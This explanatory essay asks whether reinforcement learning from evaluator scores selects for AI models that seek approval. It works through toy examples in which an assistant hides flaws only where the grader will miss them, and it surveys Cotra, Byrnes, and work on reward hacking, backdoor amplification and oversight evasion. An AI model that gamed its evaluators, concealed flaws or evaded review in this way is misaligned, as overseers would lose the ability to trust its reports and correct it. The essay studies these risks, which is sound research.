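# Can any evaluator-based training signal avoid selecting for pleasing the evaluator?

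## Training by evaluation and what it means to please the evaluator

Chatbots, coding agents and other AI models get much of their final training from evaluation. The model produces an output, an evaluator scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of output become more likely. The evaluator may be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI. Any evaluator can only score what it can observe, which may differ from what the developers want. For example, a rater who sees only the conversation may give a customer-service model the same score for solving a customer's problem as for merely convincing the customer that it has.

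Researchers therefore ask whether this kind of training tends to produce models that aim for the evaluator's approval instead of trying to do the task. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, has argued that a better evaluator would not remove this tendency, because models would still earn reward by winning approval. Judging her argument requires understanding how a score changes a model and distinguishing between winning approval and wanting it.

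### From a score to a changed model

A large language model starts out as a predictor of text. Its developers first train it to continue passages from the web, and then to imitate sample answers, so that it replies to a question instead of adding more questions to the list. Neither stage needs an evaluator. Evaluation comes in with reinforcement learning, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes as a short cycle:

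1. The developers draw a prompt from a collection.
2. The model writes several answers to it. Generation involves some randomness, so the answers differ. Seen this way, as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, the model is a "policy".
3. The evaluator's judgment of each answer becomes a number, the reward.
4. The algorithm changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behavior, so that well-rewarded answers become more probable and poorly rewarded ones less so.

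"Well-rewarded" here means better than some baseline. In REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family, one answer changes the weights by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives that answer, $r$ for its reward, $b$ for the baseline and $\alpha$ for the step size. The last factor is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make this answer more likely. If the answer beat the baseline, the weights move that way; if it fell short, they move the opposite way; and the size of the move is proportional to the margin. A common baseline is the average reward of the other answers to the same prompt. When all the answers to a prompt score the same, $r-b$ is zero and the model learns nothing from it. For this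 reason, Lambert reports, many developers keep only those problems that their starting model solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

Companies use more elaborate training systems. These cap the size of each update, for example, and often penalize the model for drifting far from where it started. But reward plays the same role in them. It is usually a single number for a whole answer, which may be thousands of words long, so the update strengthens whatever in the weights made that answer more likely, including things unrelated to its merits. This tendency is usually called "selection pressure".

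### What does the scoring

People are the most obvious evaluators. They find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one, so developers mostly collect comparisons. Collecting them is slow and expensive. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten.

Because of that cost, people rarely score each answer during reinforcement learning. Developers use their comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual method assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

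$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

A one-point gap between two answers' scores corresponds to a 73 percent chance that the evaluator prefers the higher-scoring answer. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022. It used comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, which then scored the policy's answers to about 31,000 prompts.

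For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a model of anyone's preferences. A script compares the final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lambert gives the example of a Fibonacci function tested on the inputs 0, 1 and 10. A correct function would pass, but so would one that only stored those three answers. An AI judge is an intermediate option between the reward model and the test suite. It is a language model that grades answers, often against a list of criteria for the particular prompt, at less than a cent per judgment.

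All of these scores are proxies. A rater responds to what they notice, a reward model reproduces the patterns and mistakes in past ratings, and a test suite covers the inputs somebody thought to include.

### A flaw to disclose or hide

Suppose a shop asks an AI assistant for a program that totals its monthly sales. The assistant writes the program, then finds that it skips any sale made after midnight. The assistant has no time left to fix this, but it can either mention the flaw in its report or leave it out.

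The score for that choice depends on the evaluator. A hurried rater who reads the report without running the program might give 0.4 to the report that admits a flaw and 0.8 to the one that omits it. A reward model built from such raters' choices would probably also score the second report higher. A test suite with no late-night sales gives both versions full marks. A careful rater who checks the totals against the till might give 0.8 for admitting the flaw and 0.2 for hiding it.

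With only two possible answers, it is easy to follow the weight update by hand. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh give the rule for this kind of toy case, in which each answer has one adjustable number and the difference between the numbers fixes the odds. Start the assistant at even odds, with a step size of 1, and hold the baseline at 0.6. Under the hurried rater, an answer that hides the flaw beats the baseline by 0.2, and the chance of hiding goes up to about 55 percent. If the assistant discloses the next time, it falls 0.2 short, and the chance of hiding goes up again, to about 60 percent. Averaged over which answer the assistant happens to give, the log-odds of hiding change at each step by

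$$2\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{hide}}-r_{\text{disclose}})$$

where $p$ is the current chance of hiding. The baseline has dropped out (its job is to reduce noise), and the direction of the push depends only on the difference between the two scores. The expression has no term for whether the sales total is right, for what the shop wanted, or for why the assistant kept quiet. The factor $p(1-p)$ matters too: it is close to zero once the assistant almost always hides, so even a switch to the careful rater would then act slowly at first, because there would be hardly any disclosures to reward.

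A real model has no separate parameters for the two answers. It uses the same weights in thousands of other situations, so training it toward hiding here can change its behavior elsewhere, and we can't work out how from the formula.

Which actions share a score also matters. The developers might ask the assistant afterwards whether anything was wrong with its work, and reward that reply separately. *Fitness-Seekers*, a Redwood Research essay on the motives that training can select for, treats such a confession as a distinct episode because it is rewarded separately. The assistant could then earn full reward for hiding the flaw in its report and full reward again for admitting it later.

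### Behavior, habit and motive

An assistant can win approval without seeking it. If it reports the midnight flaw because it reports every flaw it finds, and the careful rater happens to value that, it scores well for the intended reason. An assistant can also win approval for bad behavior without considering the evaluator. In April 2025 an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model so agreeable that it affirmed a user who claimed to be both a god and a prophet. Lambert suggests that people's ratings can produce such behavior by giving too much weight to supportiveness and too little to accuracy. That explanation doesn't require the model to know that raters exist.

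Specification gaming is narrower than winning approval: it means earning reward by a route the developers did not intend. The standard example is an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which circled endlessly, crashing into targets for points, and never finished the race. It had no concept of a judge. A language model can game a specification in the same mindless way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, give the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as ones to skip. The shop's assistant might have picked up a habit of ending every report with "no known issues". The habit hides the flaw and collects the hurried rater's 0.8, and no belief about the rater plays any part. (Many writers call all such behavior "reward hacking", a phrase that some also use for deliberate pursuit of reward.)

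Reward-seeking requires a representation of the evaluator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the fuller paper on the same work from OpenAI and Apollo Research, counts a model as reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its evaluator and lets its beliefs about what the evaluator rewards guide its behavior. This takes some situational awareness, because the model must know what it is, how its training works and who evaluates it. A model can seek reward without gaming the evaluation. Under the careful rater, for example, a reward-seeking assistant discloses the flaw every time.

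Nor is it enough for the model to think about the evaluator. An assistant might work out that the rater would prefer silence and then disclose anyway. What counts is whether its behavior would change if its belief about the evaluator changed and everything else stayed the same:

| What decides the assistant's report | If it believes the evaluator marks down admitted flaws | If it believes the evaluator rewards admitted flaws |
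|---|---|---|
| The shop needs to know | Discloses | Discloses |
| A habit of reporting no issues | Hides | Hides |
| Its belief about what will score well | Hides | Discloses |

Real models will not fit neatly into one row. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree and as a property of a model on a given range of inputs. The same model may follow a rough sense of what satisfies users in ordinary chat but reason explicitly about graders in a coding task that resembles its training.

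The table also shows why "training favors hiding" and "the model wants approval" are different claims. Training favors hiding if hiding scores better on average, which anyone with the scores can check. Wanting approval is a claim about what is going on inside the model, and so about what it would do in a new situation where getting approval and doing the task well required different actions. Under the hurried rater, training favors hiding, and the model could adapt to that through the rote habit or through a belief about raters. It could also learn to check its work less, since an assistant that finds no flaw has nothing to disclose.

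Reward-seekers also differ in why they want approval. One assistant might hide the flaw because a high score is its ultimate goal. Another might hide it because it expects a low score to lead to retraining, which would threaten some other goal it has. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both, since they behave alike as long as someone is judging them. Their behavior differs once the judging stops or no longer has consequences, because the second assistant then has no reason to keep earning approval. The first is then harder to predict, because its goal no longer has a clear meaning.

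### A weak question and a strong one

People who worry that training selects for pleasing the evaluator may be asking either of two questions. The weak question is whether the training signal ever counts against evaluator-pleasing as a motive. A reward-seeking assistant with accurate beliefs about its evaluator always gives whichever answer scores higher. Updates also push toward the higher-scoring answer, so they never push against this assistant. Højmark and colleagues likewise argue that training has no way to penalize a reward-seeker that predicts its grader correctly. A reward-seeker with mistaken beliefs does lose reward, but the resulting update may correct the belief and leave the motive unchanged.

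This conclusion is fairly modest, because it also holds for other motives. Under the careful rater, an assistant that discloses flaws for the shop's sake never loses reward either. A motive can survive training that does not penalize it, but the lack of a penalty does not produce the motive.

The strong question is whether training on an evaluator's judgments produces models with this motive. For that to happen, reward-seeking must first appear in the model's behavior, and then something must strengthen it more than the alternatives. Under the hurried rater, the candid assistant loses 0.4 on every flawed job, while the reward-seeker and the assistant with the rote habit lose nothing. The rater's errors therefore favor reward-seeking over candor, but not over the rote habit. With a perfect evaluator, candor and reward-seeking earn the same score, so something other than the scores must determine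 which one training strengthens.

Simple reasoning about the update can answer much of the weak question. The strong question depends on what neural networks learn in practice, so answering it takes experiments. Højmark and colleagues found that reward-seeking trended upward over one of OpenAI's training runs, which is evidence for answering yes to the strong question, though it comes from a single family of models.

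## The argument that a better evaluator only moves the target

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known case for answering yes to both questions in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). The essay imagines a company called Magma training a model called Alex to do research at a computer. The last stage of training is reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with much of the reward coming from people's judgments of Alex's work. The essay's main claim is that such a model would eventually try to take control from humans if its developers raced ahead and took only the obvious precautions. That claim rests on a narrower one about training, which can be judged separately, and on further assumptions about how powerful Alex becomes and how Magma uses it. The narrower claim is that Alex would learn to make its behavior look as good as possible to its evaluators,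 and would knowingly disregard their intent where the two conflict. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

### Cotra's argument in four steps

Her reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Training strengthens whatever wins the evaluator's approval.
2. Every real evaluator errs somewhere, so some worse answers score higher than better ones.
3. A capable model can tell where the evaluator errs.
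4. Therefore a policy that tracks approval never scores below a policy that tracks the developers' intent, and it scores higher wherever the evaluator errs.

Step 1 restates the update rule in words. For step 2, Cotra asks what would have happened if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s. If Alex had discovered that the Earth goes around the sun, it would have received more reward by keeping quiet, and she doubts that today's engineers are free of comparable errors. People also tend to underrate rare disasters and harms spread thinly over many victims. Alex might therefore make Magma's supply chain more efficient day to day but more fragile in a rare shortage, and raters would notice only the efficiency.

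The same problem arises with automated evaluators. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked, then tried a pass-or-fail reward on models in which they had planted something to find. Both rewards failed because the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. A judge that compared two investigations of the same model worked better. This is good evidence for step 2 but weaker evidence for step 3, since an auditor can learn to sound alarmed without any idea of who is judging it.

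Step 3 involves situational awareness. Cotra compares Alex to an English major who knows how a professor's politics affect the grading of essays. Alex would have plenty of information about its own situation, because it works with people constantly, its developers tell it what it is, and it has to understand how training works to do machine-learning research. In 2022 she thought existing models had too little awareness and creativity to play the training game, so she was forecasting about later ones.

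### What the simple remedies do to the incentive

Cotra considers several measures that developers were already using when she wrote, and expects them to remove most of the bad behavior that Magma can recognize and test for. But she thinks they would only "change the nature of the game Alex plays", because Alex would still do best by working out what scores well.

Cotra's *Appendices* to the essay illustrate the use of more thoughtful raters with a deliberately cartoonish scheme in which Alex talks to third graders while sixth graders judge its honesty, then to sixth graders while ninth graders judge, and so on up. Cotra agrees that having somebody better informed check Alex each time would stop some kinds of deception. But it might not teach Alex to be honest with everybody, because Alex would know that the chain ends with the best-informed people Magma can hire, and could behave as if they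 were always the judges. It would then have no reason to lie about anything they know, but would still gain from whatever they get wrong.

Magma might also require Alex to justify its actions. Cotra writes that this should work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are easy to check. In economics or policy, the evidence leaves a lot of room for interpretation, and the most persuasive argument is often not the most correct one. People would score the justifications too, so training would also reward Alex for making them persuasive. Raters can also be wrong about what good evidence looks like, as the Church's scholars would have been if they had asked Alex to argue from scripture.

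Adversarial training means staging opportunities to misbehave. Magma could show Alex an apparent security hole that would let it edit its own scores, then give it a large negative reward for using the hole. Alex would become less sure which opportunities were real, and Cotra expects it to pass up some it could have exploited safely. But this training can't cover opportunities that nobody could have staged. If Alex can recognize a software vulnerability only because it knows something about the hardware that no Magma engineer knows, it can be fairly confident that the vulnerability is not a trap.

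She reaches a similar verdict on other measures. If developers penalize bad behavior they discover later, Alex should aim for the score that remains after the corrections. If they use a more varied set of raters and situations, some biases may cancel out, but flattery works on almost everybody. Variety could even backfire, because a model that keeps meeting unfamiliar situations may do better by predicting what will score well than by following a simple habit of being helpful.

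She concludes that straightforward honesty can at best tie, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realize that dishonesty pays.

### A thousand tasks under three evaluators

To see how much a better evaluator changes, suppose the shop's assistant from the earlier example writes 1,000 programs. Of these, 900 are flawless and score 1 each. The other 100 each have a flaw like the missing midnight sales. Disclosing a flaw scores 0.5. Hiding it scores 1 if the evaluator misses it and 0 otherwise.

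Consider three policies: always disclosing, always hiding, and hiding only the flaws that the evaluator will miss while disclosing the rest. If the evaluator misses $m$ of the 100 flaws, the totals are

$$\text{disclose} = 950, \qquad \text{always hide} = 900 + m, \qquad \text{hide selectively} = 950 + \tfrac{m}{2}$$

| Flaws the evaluator misses | Always disclose | Always hide | Hide only what the evaluator will miss |
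|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 950 | 960 | 980 |
| 6 | 950 | 906 | 953 |
| 0 | 950 | 900 | 950 |

With the poor evaluator, even indiscriminate hiding scores 10 points higher than disclosure. When the misses are cut from 60 to 6, indiscriminate hiding scores 44 points lower than disclosure, and training would select strongly against it. The selective hider, which models the evaluator, still beats the honest policy by $m/2$ as long as the evaluator misses anything. When the evaluator misses nothing, the selective hider hides nothing and ties.

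This is a small example of Cotra's argument. But the shop is much better off with the better evaluator, even if the assistant's motive is exactly the same, and the slogan about moving the target leaves this out. In the table, the selective hider's lead falls from 30 points to 3, and the number of flaws it hides falls from 60 to 6.

The lead also depends on how much the assistant's score drops when it admits a flaw. If an admitted flaw scored 1, hiding it would gain nothing, however bad the evaluator was. But then a flawed program with an honest report would score as well as a flawless program, and the assistant would have no incentive to write correct code.

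Crude cheating seems to be falling. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The decline is welcome, but it doesn't show which of the table's other two columns is replacing "always hide", because we would expect a better evaluator to make "always hide" less common in either case.

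### Punishing the lie or punishing its discovery

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, gets to a similar place by asking what the learner can infer from its rewards. Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on things visible from outside the model, meaning its outputs, its actions and the state of the world. Human ratings, reward models and test suites all fit this description. (Rewards that depend on what happens inside the model are a separate case, and Byrnes is more hopeful about some of them.)

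Under a behaviorist reward, punishing lies looks the same to the learner as punishing getting caught, because an undiscovered lie is never penalized. The evaluator in the earlier example finds 40 flaws and misses 60. On the 40 it finds, the rules "never hide a flaw" and "never hide a flaw that the evaluator will find" call for the same report, so no penalty on those tasks can teach the assistant one rule over the other. The rules differ only on the 60 it misses, where the second rule earns twice as much. As Byrnes puts it, the reward inconsistently reinforces following the rules, but consistently reinforces following them unless you can get away with breaking them. He expects the model to end up with the motivation that is reinforced consistently.

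Byrnes argues against the natural reply, which is to set traps, or "honeypots", and punish the model whenever it falls for one. In his view, punishment can teach which attempts fail without removing the wish to make them. In his example, a prisoner tries to escape a few times, and the guards catch him and punish him harshly each time. Later, a riot leaves the guards dead and the front door open, and a bus outside is about to drive the other prisoners to a country that won't send them back. If punishment had removed his wish to escape, he would stay and wait for the police, but he obviously gets on the bus. Similarly, a person who buys a lousy scone concludes that this one was lousy and goes on liking good scones.

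The example undermines the idea that punishing failed attempts must remove the desire behind them. But the man wanted to be free before anyone punished him, and a language model may start reinforcement learning with no wish to hide flaws. For training to create that wish, the model has to break rules successfully and earn reward for it, which is a separate claim. A weight update also isn't much like solitary confinement, because it acts directly on whatever in the network produced the behavior. That could include both the inclination to hide flaws and the belief about what the evaluator will notice, and I don't think the analogy can show which of the two changes more.

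Byrnes's concern is also broader than reward-seeking. Cotra's Alex deliberately pursues what its evaluators will reward. Byrnes allows that a model might sincerely want to write a good scientific paper, with no interest in impressing its graders, and still learn that breaking rules unnoticed is a good way to get the paper written. He expects models to care about the graders, but his argument doesn't require it.

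He concedes that today's language models differ from the AI he mostly has in mind. Nobody has built that AI yet, and it would learn as he thinks brains do, by making plans and foreseeing their consequences. He says language models get most of their competence from pretraining, and that reinforcement learning from human ratings is a weak optimizer by comparison. If developers push it too far, the model produces something like the word "bean" over and over rather than a clever plot, and developers prevent that by limiting the size of the updates. Training on human ratings also tends to reward behavior over short stretches, so it does little to train a model to plan far ahead.

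Byrnes is less reassuring about reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Models trained that way have often lied and cheated, and he suspects that more of this training would gradually dilute the good behavior that comes from pretraining. His concession therefore depends on how much of a model's competence comes from reinforcement learning, which can change.

### Models may never try the strategy

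Reinforcement learning strengthens only what the model does. If the assistant never chooses its report by predicting how the evaluator will judge it, the extra reward has nothing to reinforce. The selective hider's policy would still score 980 points, but no model would be following it.

The starting frequency matters a good deal even when it is above zero. Apply the two-answer update rule from the Edinburgh slides, with a step size of 1, to the choice between always disclosing and hiding selectively. The average push per task is

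$$2\,p(1-p)\times\frac{m/2}{1000}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the assistant uses the selective strategy. Starting from 1 percent, it takes about 1,800 tasks on average for selective hiding to reach even odds if the evaluator misses 60 flaws, and about 18,000 if it misses 6. Starting from 0.1 percent, both figures are more than nine times larger. The absolute numbers mean nothing for a real model, whose step sizes and shared weights are quite different. But the ratios give an idea of how a better evaluator and a rarer strategy each slow the process down.

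Rarity is still weak protection, because reinforcement learning can make a highly rewarded behavior common even if it hardly ever appeared beforehand. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, used poisoned training examples to teach two models to call a tool that an attacker controlled. After this stage, the attack succeeded in at most 0.2 percent of cases. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no change to the reward or the data, then raised the rate to between 40 and 98 percent on inputs like those in training, because the tool always returned correct answers and calling it earned more reward than the model's own attempts did. The poisoned examples had planted this behavior, so the experiment doesn't show that models come up with such strategies unaided.

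Cotra thinks nobody would need to plant the idea of maximizing reward in a model. By the time reinforcement learning begins, the model has read many papers about it, and she suggests that it might start trying to maximize reward almost immediately. That is plausible, but a model can know what reward is without pursuing it, and she doesn't estimate how often a model just starting reinforcement learning pursues reward.

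### Models may misjudge the evaluator

The 953 in the table is the score for an assistant that knows exactly which six flaws the evaluator will miss. Suppose the assistant recognizes all of those but also mistakes one in ten of the other flaws for safe ones. When the evaluator misses 60 flaws, this adds four errors, which lower the assistant's score by 2 points, to 978. When the evaluator misses 6, it adds about nine errors, and the score drops to about 948, which is now less than the honest policy earns.

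So a better evaluator reduces what an assistant can gain by hiding flaws, and also makes it harder to tell which flaws it can hide safely. If the assistant guesses badly, training may discourage hiding. Developers can strengthen this effect by raising the penalty. Under the original scores, hiding a flaw raises the assistant's expected score whenever the evaluator is more likely than not to miss it. If detected hiding scored −9 instead of 0, the chance of a miss would have to exceed 95 percent.

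A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that overseers don't have to be perfect, only good enough that the model in training can't systematically exploit them. That is a much lower bar, though the commenter admits it is still high. The hope that evaluators could improve alongside the model also sets a lower but still high bar. Byrnes replied that he was talking about what the model would like to do if it were sure of getting away with it. On his view, rewarding a few evasions in trivial cases could be enough to teach the model to want to evade its overseers, much as a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure may later want to visit outer space.

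Step 3 can be repaired by assuming that the model's confidence is well calibrated, even if it doesn't know everything. It then hides a flaw only when the odds favor hiding, and discloses the flaw when in doubt. Such a model will sometimes score worse than the honest policy on a single task, but its expected score is never lower. An overconfident model has no such guarantee. Byrnes's prisoner example was meant to show whether an overconfident model's losses make it more honest or just more careful.

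### Training stops short of the optimum

Reinforcement learning rarely finds the best available policy, as Byrnes acknowledges. In the 1,000-task example with the good evaluator, the best policy beats the honest one by 3 points in 950, or about a third of a percent. Developers might well end training before such a small difference has much effect, and random variation in the scores could obscure it.

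Cotra replies that it would be "dangerous and brittle" to bet on deep learning being powerful enough to produce a transformative model, yet weak enough to favor nice behavior that predictably gets less reward. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may fall short of the optimum in many ways, but we shouldn't expect it to fall short in the way that suits us.

This seems right to me when the reward gap is large, as Cotra expects it to be because she thinks people have big blind spots. It is much less convincing when the gap is small. In the appendices she allows that if honesty earned almost as much as playing the training game, some tendency for honesty to be simpler or more natural could decide which one the model learns, though she is far from certain of it. I think this is the main weakness in the idea that better evaluators only move the target. Although better evaluators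 can't make the honest policy score highest, they can bring the scores close enough together that something else determines what the model learns.

### The weak conclusion and the strong one

The weak conclusion still holds after these tests, with a small amendment. A reward-seeker with well-calibrated beliefs about its evaluator never expects reward-seeking to reduce its reward, however much the evaluator improves.

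The strong conclusion, that training will produce such models, needs more than the four steps. In a footnote, Cotra explains that by "incentivized" she means that Alex would get more reward for playing the training game than for behaving in other ways. She believes training would find that pattern, but treats this as a separate question. She also says she isn't confident even in her narrower claim about what happens if developers take no special precautions.

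Others have since become more worried. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on human ratings, warned at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'* for Forbes Australia. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better evaluators to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

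Cotra has described the kind of evidence that would shift her view. Researchers would show that a model has some ability, such as recognizing the color red, and set up training that rewards using it. They would then correctly predict that the model will do something else, such as approach purple objects. They would have to do this many times, in different domains. Nobody has done that for the ability to predict an evaluator, but researchers have begun to measure what training does to motives. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for working out which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments on that subject are still mostly qualitative, like Cotra's and Byrnes's.

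The early results are mixed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat Højmark and colleagues' test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not see the upward trend they had found. Olmo may never have tried predicting its grader, or it may have had too little to gain from doing so. These explanations have very different implications for more capable models.

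## When pleasing the evaluator and helping would be the same thing

The natural reply to Cotra is that a good enough evaluator makes no mistakes for a model to exploit. In the example of the thousand programs, the selective hider and the honest assistant gave the shop identical reports once the evaluator missed nothing. With an evaluator like that, a model could get approval only by helping.

Whether the reply works depends on what has to match. Write $E$ for the evaluator's score and $H$ for how much an output actually helps. Suppose for now that $H$ is a definite quantity, whether it means what the user needs or what the user would approve of on reflection. $E$ and $H$ can then agree to three different extents:

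1. They rank the outputs that the model has produced in training the same way.
2. They rank every output that the model could produce in those situations the same way, including outputs it has never tried.
3. They also agree in situations where no evaluator is present. There, $E$ has to mean the score that the evaluator would give if it looked.

### How each kind of agreement can fail to bring the next

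Developers can have experts check a sample of past outputs to see whether pleasing the evaluator matched helping, but the match may not extend to new outputs. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) used a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The goal is short commutes and the score is average speed, and the two are correlated under ordinary human driving. When the cars were trained on average speed alone, they learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic already on the highway moved freely, while the drivers behind the blockage waited indefinitely. People rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a sample of human driving would not have exposed the flaw.

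Even if pleasing the evaluator and helping are the same for every possible output in training, they can still differ in work that nobody scores. Suppose the evaluator catches every flaw in any sales program the assistant could write. The shop then lets the assistant negotiate with suppliers overnight. Nobody scores the negotiations, and the evaluator knows nothing about supply contracts and would misjudge them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives a related example of a hypothetical coding model that learns to aim for getting its changes deployed. While people review its work closely, writing good code serves that aim fairly well. Given more permissions and less oversight, the model plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

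Even the third kind of agreement concerns only what the evaluator would say. A model whose goal is actual approval can't get any when nobody is looking, so a model's behavior when unobserved depends on its goal. Perfect agreement in training doesn't determine what that goal is.

### Why agreement across all policies is so demanding

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* how close two reward functions must be for optimizing one never to lower the expected score under the other. They call a pair of reward functions "hackable" if some change of policy raises the expected score under one and lowers it under the other. Two functions are "equivalent" if they rank all policies the same way, and a function is "trivial" if it gives every policy the same score.

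An evaluator can rank every output correctly and still be hackable. Suppose the shop's assistant can disclose a flaw fully, add a vague note that the figures may be incomplete, or say nothing. Full disclosure is worth 10 to the shop, the vague note 6 and silence 0. The evaluator scores them 10, 2 and 0, which is the right order.

| Policy | Evaluator's average score $E$ | Actual help $H$ |
|---|---|---|
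| Always disclose fully | 10 | 10 |
| Always add the vague note | 2 | 6 |
| Toss a coin between full disclosure and silence | 5 | 5 |
| Always keep silent | 0 | 0 |

If the assistant switches from the vague note to the coin toss, its score rises by 3 and the shop is worse off by 1. The evaluator's only mistake was undervaluing the vague note.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens almost always. If policies may choose at random, any two reward functions that are neither equivalent nor trivial are hackable. The reason is geometric. A policy's expected score is a weighted sum, with weights given by how often the policy takes each action in each state. Each reward function therefore has one direction in which it rises fastest. Let $u_E$ and $u_H$ be those directions, as vectors of length 1, and let $\theta$ be the angle between them. Now move in the direction $u_E-u_H$:

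$$(u_E-u_H)\cdot u_E = 1-\cos\theta, \qquad (u_E-u_H)\cdot u_H = \cos\theta-1$$

Unless $\theta$ is zero, the first number is positive and the second is negative, so this move raises $E$ and lowers $H$. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't prevent this, because there is still room to move in every direction among them.

Limiting the model to a finite list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, a score that counts only the attic and bedroom is safe because no plan with a higher score cleans fewer rooms. A score that counts only the attic is unsafe because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. They prove that for any finite list, some safe score exists that is neither trivial nor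 equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line.

This weakens the reply less than it might seem. In the table, full disclosure is the best policy under both columns, so training that maximized $E$ would also maximize $H$. The definition also ignores size, so a pair counts as hackable even if the reversal leaves the user only a millionth of a point worse off. And a real network can't adjust its answer to each prompt independently, because it has far fewer weights than there are combinations of prompts and answers. The policies it can reach may therefore not allow any change that raises $E$ while lowering $H$. For infinite policy sets restricted in this way, Skalse and colleagues found examples of both hackable and unhackable pairs. They also say that their definition is arguably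 too strict, and that a hackable score need not lead to hacking.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a gloomier conclusion by analyzing where an optimized model would put its effort. They assume that good work has $N$ separate qualities, that the evaluator covers only $K$ of them, and that effort is limited. The evaluation and the intended goal each drive part of the model's behavior. Both give weight to the qualities the evaluator covers, but only the intended goal gives weight to the rest, so the model neglects them.

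They also expect coverage to get worse as models use more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every tool and every pair needs a check, 10 tools require at least 55 checks and 100 tools require at least 5,050. A developer who can run five checks per tool would cover at most 91 percent of what needs checking with 10 tools, and at most 10 percent with 100.

This result assumes that effort spent on one quality never improves another. In real work, it often does. For example, an assistant whose evaluator checks only the sales totals still has to handle late-night sales correctly if the totals include them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise points out that a single number can perfectly represent the ordering that a particular task needs. If an evaluator doesn't check some qualities, that is a reason to expect neglect, but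 how much depends on how closely those qualities are tied to the checked ones.

### Why a proxy helps before it hurts

Training on an imperfect score often improves the real outcome for a while and then makes it worse. Researchers have measured this rise and fall in language models trained against reward models. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains it with the same geometry.

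Suppose the shop's assistant has an hour to spare each day. It can do nothing, polish the layout of its report, or test the program on rare cases. The evaluator scores these 0, 2 and 1, but their real worth is 0, 1 and 2. At first the assistant picks at random, so the average score and the average real worth are both 1. The possible policies form a triangle with one action at each corner, and training moves the policy in the direction that raises $E$, the average score, fastest.

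At first, that means replacing idleness with polishing, while the chance of testing stays at one third. By the time the assistant is never idle, $E$ has risen to 1.67 and $H$ to 1.33. The policy has reached an edge of the triangle, and the only way to raise $E$ further is to replace testing with polishing. Doing so raises $E$ to 2 but lowers $H$ back to 1.

In larger problems, the triangle becomes a many-sided solid with flat faces. If the angle between the directions of $E$ and $H$ is less than 90 degrees, the path's first stretch through the interior always raises both. The path has to turn each time it hits a face, and after any turn it may start to lower $H$. A smaller angle makes this less likely, so a better evaluator helps. Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments with randomly generated rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of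 30,400 cases. That figure depends on how they generated the environments, so it isn't an estimate for language models.

They also derive a rule for stopping in time. The developers need an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the evaluator's score and the true one. They should stop as soon as

$$\frac{\text{gain in } E}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{(steepest possible gain in } E \text{ per unit of distance)}$$

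In the example, the angle is 60 degrees, so the threshold is 87 percent of the steepest rate. At the edge of the triangle the rate drops to 50 percent, so the developers stop exactly where $H$ peaks. But they would also stop there if the evaluator were perfect, and would then lose a sixth of the available score unnecessarily. In the experiments, the rule prevented every decline but lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

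If the true angle is larger than the developers believed, the guarantee no longer holds. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but trustworthy source such as expert judgment. That is reasonable when experts can tell good work from bad, but Cotra's argument is mostly about work they can't judge reliably.

### How a small error can cost everything

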